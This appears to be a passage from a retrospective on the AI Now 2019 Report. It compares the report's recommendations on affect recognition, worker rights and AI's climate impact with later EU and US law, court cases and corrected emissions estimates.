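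- **Personality:** The institute's definition of affect recognition included software that claims to detect personality. The EU's definition covers emotions and intentions. The Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", but conscientiousness is not obviously an emotion under any name. Profiles like the ones Airtame bought may therefore be legal.
- **Expressions:** Recording that someone smiled is not emotion recognition, although concluding that they are happy is. The Commission's example is a broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile. An employer could presumably set a smiling target for its staff and say nothing about their feelings.

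The gap for text is especially odd because El-Tawil and colleagues' most successful model used transcripts. So the EU has banned methods that mostly work badly, but not one that may work much better. This is reasonable if the objection is to bad science, but it does little to protect a candidate who wants to keep their feelings private.

### Insurance, pain and policing

The table compares Recommendation 1 with the EU ban for each use. The institute's four examples did not include policing, but a criminal investigation clearly involves important decisions about someone's life.

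| Use of affect recognition | Recommendation 1 | Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ban | Banned, if the system uses biometric data |
| Judging students | Ban | Banned, if the system uses biometric data |
| Setting insurance prices | Ban | Not banned |
| Assessing a patient's pain | Ban | Not banned, since pain does not count as an emotion |
| Assessing criminal suspects | Ban, by implication | Not banned |

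The EU's reasons for the prohibition seem to support a wider ban than the one it passed. Lawmakers' two reasons were doubts about the science, which apply equally to all five uses, and the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools, which the Commission uses to explain why the ban covers only those settings. But an insurer also has power over its customers, and the police have far more power over a suspect than a manager has over a cashier. In her TIME essay, Crawford cited an August 2021 Brookings Institution publication that suggested banning police use completely.

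Emotion recognition that remains legal generally falls into the Act's "high-risk" category. Companies will have to assign oversight to people who understand the system's limits and have the authority to intervene, and whoever uses the system must tell people that it is operating on them. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them. The new date for emotion recognition is 2 December 2027. Like the institute's 2018 proposal, human oversight cannot make a meaningless score valid.

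Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that nobody had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. Responsibility for enforcement is also split among different bodies. Under a bill that Ireland published in February 2026, for example, the Workplace Relations Commission would enforce the emotion recognition ban in employment, while other bodies would enforce other prohibitions. The ban may still have had an effect, since some companies may have complied quietly.

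The United States has no comparable federal ban. An Illinois law, which SHRM described as the first of its kind in the country, requires employers to get candidates' consent before using AI to analyze their video interviews. The law was passed before the institute's report came out and took effect just afterward, in January 2020. HireVue supports the law, which allows the company to keep selling its product.

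### How much did the report cause?

The order of events fits the idea that the report was influential, but fits other explanations equally well. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, described 2019 as a year of growing criticism of emotion-related AI from several directions. Barrett and her colleagues published their review that July, and the main affective computing conference held its first panel on misuses of the technology. EPIC filed its complaint in November. The human rights organization ARTICLE 19 also campaigned against the technology and set out its case in its *Emotion recognition technology report*.

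HireVue's executives spoke of public concern in general and did not mention the institute in any of the statements above. EPIC's complaint is the more likely trigger, because EPIC named the company and asked a regulator to act. Microsoft said it had worked with "internal and external researchers" but did not name them. Crawford's job at Microsoft gave her an obvious way to be heard there, but this doesn't establish that she changed the decision. Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’*, credited years of warnings from activists and academics as a group.

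The influence of Barrett and her colleagues on the EU law is fairly clear, while AI Now's can only be inferred. The law's explanatory text criticizes emotion recognition for "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", which are three of the four criteria the psychologists used in their review. In the Commission's guidelines, the footnote supporting the doubts about accuracy cites that review and a July 2019 American Civil Liberties Union article about it, but not AI Now.

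The institute could still have influenced the law by publicizing the review and turning its cautious conclusions into a demand that politicians could adopt. The footnote does not record everything that persuaded legislators, and Crawford lists the European Parliament among the bodies she has advised, so she may have had a route to the people who wrote the law. But she could have advised the parliament without persuading it. The law's content also gives some reason to doubt the institute's influence, since Recommendation 1 lists insurance and pain assessment alongside hiring and schools, but the law does not ban affect recognition for insurance or pain assessment.

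## Have the report's claims about worker organizing and AI's climate impact held up?

Crawford and colleagues' first recommendation was to ban affect recognition, but they also described how employers manage people with software and how workers were fighting back. Their account of the problem has held up, though several of the victories they celebrated in 2019 did not last.

### Managed by software

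Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, pace or pay workers. In an Amazon warehouse, a scanner records how fast each person handles packages, and software compares that rate with a target. On Uber, an app offers drivers rides and sets the pay. Crawford and colleagues argued that such systems give employers more power over low-paid workers, who often cannot see how the software reached a decision or find anyone to argue with. They recommended that workers have the right to contest these systems (Recommendation 6).

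In their October 2019 talk, the institute's founders said that Uber had cut drivers' pay without warning through an app update and that DoorDash, a delivery company, was "quite literally" stealing tips. The accusation against DoorDash was blunt but fair. The company guaranteed workers a minimum for each delivery and counted the customer's tip toward it, so a tip often saved DoorDash money and left the worker's pay unchanged. DoorDash dropped this system in 2019, and in February 2025 it agreed to pay nearly $17 million to settle a case brought by New York's attorney general.

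Some governments have since created parts of the right the institute wanted. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has prohibited quotas that leave no time for breaks. The state's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under this law in 2024. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through apps. Platforms must explain account suspensions, review them on request, and have a human decide whether to close an account. They may not process data about a worker's emotional state. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so it is too early to say how well they work.

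Most other workers have no such right. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people.

The institute also hoped that organizing would help where the law didn't. It invited Abdi Muse of the Awood Center, a Minnesota workers' group that had gotten Amazon to negotiate and won concessions for warehouse workers. Amazon workers on Staten Island won a union election in April 2022, but the company challenged the result and refused to bargain.

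### AB5 and Proposition 22

California's AB5, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2019, was the biggest victory on the institute's list. The law treats a worker as an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A company that sells car rides would have trouble showing that driving is outside its usual business. Employees get a minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance, while independent contractors generally don't.

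The founders called the law an "enormous victory" that required app-based companies to give drivers the full protections of employment. That was premature, because Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers when the law took effect in January 2020, and the state sued them. A judge ordered them to comply that August, and an appeals court upheld the order in October. The order had not yet taken effect when Californians voted on Proposition 22 in November.

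Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies had written Proposition 22 to keep their drivers as contractors, and spent about $200 million on the campaign. It passed with 59% of the vote. In place of employment, it promised drivers some benefits, including at least 120% of the local minimum wage for "engaged" time, which runs from accepting a ride to finishing it. A driver who is logged in for ten hours and engaged for six is therefore guaranteed 7.2 hours' worth of the minimum wage. An employee would be owed the minimum wage for all ten hours, plus the cost of running the car. Proposition 22 pays a fixed sum per mile for that cost.

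Drivers and a union challenged the measure. A trial judge struck it down in August 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in March 2023, and California's Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in July 2024. So AB5 never made the state's ride-hailing drivers employees in practice, although it still applies to many other occupations.

In October 2025 Newsom signed AB 1340, which lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain over pay while remaining contractors. This fits Recommendation 6 quite well, since the institute had asked for collective standards as well as employee status. But the law came six years after AB5, and it was part of a deal that also reduced the insurance ride-hailing companies had to carry.

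The history of AB5 complicates the institute's view that public pressure restrains companies, because companies can organize pressure too, and in this case they had the money to organize far more of it.

### Engineers who object

Recommendation 7, the right to know and to object, was meant for better-paid technology workers. The institute was generalizing from a wave of petitions against contracts with the military and immigration authorities, with mixed results:

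- Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025.
- Microsoft employees asked the company in February 2019 to cancel a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft refused.
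- Google employees petitioned in August 2019 against working with US immigration agencies. Google did not agree to their demand.

In November 2019, shortly before the report came out, Google fired four employees who had been active in organizing, saying they had broken its data security rules. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, had helped with the immigration petition. A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organize, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally firing one of the four, Laurence Berland, and another activist, Kathryn Spiers.

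Employers have continued to fire workers who protest. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Microsoft fired several employees in 2025 over similar protests, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. Yet in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Smith credited the newspaper, which relied on leaked documents and interviews with people inside the company. The protests probably kept attention on the issue, but the newspaper's findings did more than petitions to change Microsoft's decision, which is a good argument for the right to know in Recommendation 7.

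The law still provides little of that right. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models if they report a serious danger, and it requires the largest of these companies to provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It covers a safety researcher who reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not an engineer who reports that a database she maintains is used to plan deportations. SB 53 also does not give the engineer a right to know how the database is used.

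### From the walkout to the climate

Amazon employees ran one of the most successful campaigns in the report. They wrote an open letter asking the company for a plan to end its use of fossil fuels, and 8,695 employees eventually signed it by name. Employees also planned a walkout for 20 September 2019. In an article for the institute that autumn, Dobbe and Whittaker, who co-wrote the report, said workers from 12 technology companies had joined that day's global climate strike. The workers demanded zero emissions by 2030 and no contracts with fossil fuel companies.

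The day before the walkout, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, promised that the company would reach net zero by 2040. Given the timing, the employees probably had some influence, though they had wanted a date of 2030. In April 2020, Amazon fired two of the campaign's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa. The labor board found merit in their complaint that the firings were illegal, and Amazon settled with them in 2021.

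The promise has not yet reduced Amazon's emissions. The company reported about 51 million tonnes of CO2e for 2019 and 68 million for 2024. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a new letter, this time anonymously, warning that the company was putting its rush to build AI ahead of its climate goals.

### The 600,000-pound model

The AI Now 2019 Report's best-known climate statistic was that creating one AI model for processing language can emit 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. AI Now's founders compared this to 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing.

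The number came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated that a neural architecture search emitted 626,155 pounds of CO2e, or 284 tonnes. In such a search, a program tries out thousands of designs for a model and keeps the most promising ones. Google researchers had run one to improve the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The paper's estimate for one ordinary training run of the large Transformer, however, was 192 pounds, about 3,260 times less.

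The institute could have avoided the confusion, since both numbers appear in the same small table, but the table's heading, "Training one model (GPU)", made the mistake easier to make. The founders' word, "creating", is also more defensible than Dobbe and Whittaker's "training", because a search is part of creating a new design.

The estimate for the search was itself much too high, for a reason outsiders would have struggled to spot. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explained the error. Strubell and colleagues multiplied the 979 million training steps in the search by the computation needed for each step of the large Transformer. To save money, Google had searched with a smaller version, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and gave it an eighth as much data at each step, which cut the computation by another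 factor of 8. Correcting this reduces the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes.

That still assumes ordinary chips in an average American data center. Google ran the search on its own, more efficient chips, in a building that used much less energy for cooling and other overheads. Patterson and colleagues put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate and about as much as three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back. The search used 200 chips drawing 208 watts each for 6.8 days. With 10% added for overheads, that comes to about 7,500 kilowatt-hours, and the local grid emitted 0.431 kg of CO2e per kilowatt-hour.

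Most of Patterson's co-authors worked for Google, which had an interest in a low number. But the co-authors included everyone who had run the search, so they had the records. They thanked Strubell for suggestions and admitted that the original Google paper had scattered the necessary details over several sections.

Strubell and colleagues had a better example for the institute's purpose in the logs of one of their own projects, a program that analyzes the grammar of sentences. Training it once emitted an estimated 39 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over about six months and emitted an estimated 78,468 pounds, or 36 tonnes. This estimate did not depend on guessing what another laboratory had done, and it shows that experiments before the final run can produce most of the emissions from creating a model.

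Emissions from ordinary training soon exceeded the discredited figure. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the 284 tonnes that Strubell and colleagues had attributed to the search. A table in *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, lists 539 tonnes for Meta's Llama 2 and about 1,200 for Falcon 180B, both from 2023. The same table lists only 25 to 50 tonnes for BLOOM, which is almost exactly the same size as GPT-3. Size is therefore a poor guide to emissions. Patterson and colleagues found that the choice of location alone could change emissions five- to tenfold, even within one country.

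Training is also only part of the footprint. Patterson and colleagues cited industry estimates that running finished models accounts for 80–90% of machine learning work, and a statistic about creating a model excludes that work.

### Fourteen percent by 2040

In the report's worst case, the whole technology sector could produce 14% of global greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. The figure came from a 2018 study by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi, which covered phones, computers and networks as well as data centers. According to Dobbe and Whittaker, the study assumed that data traffic and storage would keep growing exponentially, as they had for three decades.

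The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used current figures, which cover only data centers. The table draws on the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) and *AI and climate change* (2025).

| Measure | Recent figure | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centers | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand |
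| Electricity, AI-focused data centers | Grew 50% in 2025 | Triples between 2025 and 2030 |
| CO2 from electricity, all data centers | About 180 million tonnes in 2024, 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel | About 350 million tonnes in 2035 |

The last row includes emissions from all data center uses, such as email and video streaming, so AI accounts for only part of them. It does not include emissions from backup generators or chip manufacturing.

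Belkhir and Elmeligi attributed 45% of the sector's 2020 footprint to data centers. If that share still held in 2035, when the IEA figure for data centers is 350 million tonnes, the whole sector would emit very roughly 800 million tonnes, or around 1.5% of today's greenhouse gas emissions. The sector's emissions would then have to increase ninefold in five years to reach 14% by 2040.

The main problem was old data. Dobbe and Whittaker themselves noted that Belkhir and Elmeligi had to estimate data centers' 2018 energy use from 2008 figures, because companies published so little data. Data centers had since become far more efficient. Patterson and colleagues cite research in *Science* which found that their energy use had grown by only 6% since 2010, while computing capacity had grown by 550%.

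That period of flat demand is over, so the institute's concern is more reasonable today than its number was in 2019. Data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's latest outlook, published in November, projects that they will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. Since electricity use would roughly double while emissions rise by 70%, the IEA evidently expects the power to become somewhat cleaner. Developers' plans for gas turbines could prevent that. The IEA thinks 15–27 gigawatts of gas generation may be running on data center sites by 2030, mostly in the United States.

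In a new worst case, researchers at the University of Cambridge suggest that the technology industry's energy demand could be 25 times higher by 2040. Their most conservative estimate is five times higher. If data centers' electricity use kept growing at 2025's rate of 17% a year, it would grow about tenfold in 15 years. But the IEA expects growth to slow after 2030, and Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports that electric vehicles, air conditioning and industry will each add more to electricity demand by 2030 than data centers will.

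Dobbe and Whittaker's warning about efficiency has held up better than the 14% figure. They predicted that more efficient computing might lead people to do more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) calculated that good practice had cut the emissions from training a Transformer-quality model 65-fold in two years. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. Yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025, partly because making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Efficiency gains haven't prevented this growth, though that doesn't prove they caused it.

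The IEA's figures also omit the use of AI to find and extract more oil and gas, which worried the institute. In 2020 Google said it would stop building custom AI for extraction, as the striking workers had wanted. However, the IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications, such as better control of heating and factories, could cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what it expects data centers to emit. It adds that nothing currently under way would ensure such wide use.

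### What companies must disclose

The report recommended that governments require the AI industry to publish its climate impact (Recommendation 5). The mistakes in the report's statistics are a good argument for this recommendation, because in both cases researchers were estimating what companies could have measured. Patterson and colleagues drew the same lesson and urged researchers to publish energy use and emissions with their results.

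Companies have mostly disclosed less about AI's environmental costs. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, concludes that transparency about these costs has decreased as models have grown, and that rough estimates taken out of context have turned into misinformation.

A few rules now require partial disclosure:

- **EU AI Act:** Developers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They give this to regulators on request and do not have to publish it.
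- **EU energy efficiency rules:** Operators of all but small data centers must report their energy and water use every year. The public sees only totals for groups of data centers, and the reports do not separate AI from other computing.
- **California's SB 253:** Companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state must publish their emissions, with the first reports due in August 2026. The figures cover the whole company, so a reader cannot tell how much of Google's or Amazon's total comes from AI.

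None of these requires a company to publicly disclose the emissions from training or running a particular model. Some companies volunteer figures. Google said in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, but a median gives little information about the most demanding requests, and this one excluded training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the environmental cost of building a language model from start to finish, asks developers to report every stage, including failed experiments and the use of models to generate training data for other models. Its detailed accounts weaken the objection that such reporting is impractical.
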